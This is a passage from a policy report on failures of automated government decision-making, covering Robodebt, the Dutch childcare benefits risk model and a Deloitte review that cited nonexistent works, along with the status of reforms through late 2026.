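| Robodebt: expanding after the pilots | Organisational | Senior DHS managers | Reading error rates, and willingness to suspend |
| Robodebt: misleading the Ombudsman | Ethical | Senior DSS officials | Honesty |
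| Robodebt: forbidding officers to check results | Organisational | DHS managers | Authority for officers to override |
| Dutch case: using nationality as a sign of risk | Legal, ethical, technical | Managers who approved the model | Knowledge of discrimination law, and error rates by group |
| Dutch case: hiding the reasons for a score | Organisational, technical | Managers and designers | Information for the reviewing official |
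| Dutch case: reclaiming whole allowances | Legal, ethical | Parliament, courts and the tax office | A sense of proportion |
| Deloitte: citing works that did not exist | Organisational, technical | Deloitte's reviewers and the department | Someone with the job of checking sources |

Several rows include technical knowledge, but the amount needed varies greatly. Spotting the error in Robodebt required someone who could divide by 26 and check whether the answer made sense. Finding a proxy for nationality in a self-learning model requires a specialist, and a manager who knows when to bring one in.

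### How much an inquiry can prove

Inquiries can compel witnesses and read internal emails, so they often reveal pressure and concealment that an experiment would miss. But governments set them up after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose 100 agencies automate their benefit checks and managers in 40 of them rush the legal advice. If five of those 40 schemes collapse, five inquiries will find that managers rushed the legal advice. None will examine the 35 agencies that did the same thing and had no scandal. Inquiries can identify a plausible cause but can't establish how often it leads to disaster.

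Hindsight makes early warnings look clearer than they were. In 2014, DSS's lawyers raised a concern that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a manager reading their advice then did not know how the courts would rule. Managers did not have that excuse in 2018, when the draft advice was plain and people had been complaining about wrong debts for more than a year.

Neither case has a proper comparison with a similar system that worked. The nearest is DHS's earlier practice, which used the same kind of data but had an officer check each file. This suggests that removing the checks helped cause the harm, though DHS also changed the number of files, the years it covered and who had to prove the debt. Error rates from both periods would make the comparison much stronger.

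### Reforms and their status in late 2026

In 2020, the Australian government announced that it would refund A$746 million to some 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. In September 2026, it was still working on compensation and planned a law to exempt payments to about 125,000 victims from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

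The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) has 56 numbered recommendations and one unnumbered one about cabinet secrecy. The government accepted all 56, some only in principle. Seven of them call for training or for somewhere to provide it:

- Government lawyers should learn to protect their independence and to cite legal authority for their advice.
- Legal officers should learn to act on tribunal decisions.
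- All public servants should have a proper induction, training in administrative law, and training in how to document important decisions.
- The government should consider an internal college for the agency that replaced DHS.

None of these recommendations is for a course in how algorithms work, partly because Robodebt's algorithm was so simple. An inquiry into a machine-learning system might well recommend one. The commission also wanted managers to respond to feedback from frontline staff, and it wanted senior officials to spend some time in frontline jobs. That might have helped DHS's managers more than classroom training.

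Progress has been fastest on the rules for officials. In February 2026 the government told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that it had implemented all the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. It is harder to establish whether officials now give franker advice.

Progress on automated decisions themselves has been slower. The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework and a body to audit such systems. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that by early November the government had not said when a draft would appear. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill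 in September, and the lower house was still considering it. Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

The Dutch tax office stopped using the risk model in July 2020. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million over the childcare benefits case, and later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over the blacklist (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). Fines on a public body are paid with public money, so they may do little to change an individual manager's behaviour. In its annual report for 2023, the authority warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed" (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

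Deloitte apologised to the department in October 2025. By then, the department had already replaced the report with a corrected version, which it had to correct again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Australia has also introduced a system that repeats one of Robodebt's faults. Since November 2025, assessors have had to enter older people's information into a tool that decides how much home care funding each person qualifies for. The tool placed some people whose health had worsened at a lower level of support, and the assessors could not override the result. By July 2026, the department had received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reported. The Senate had passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not.
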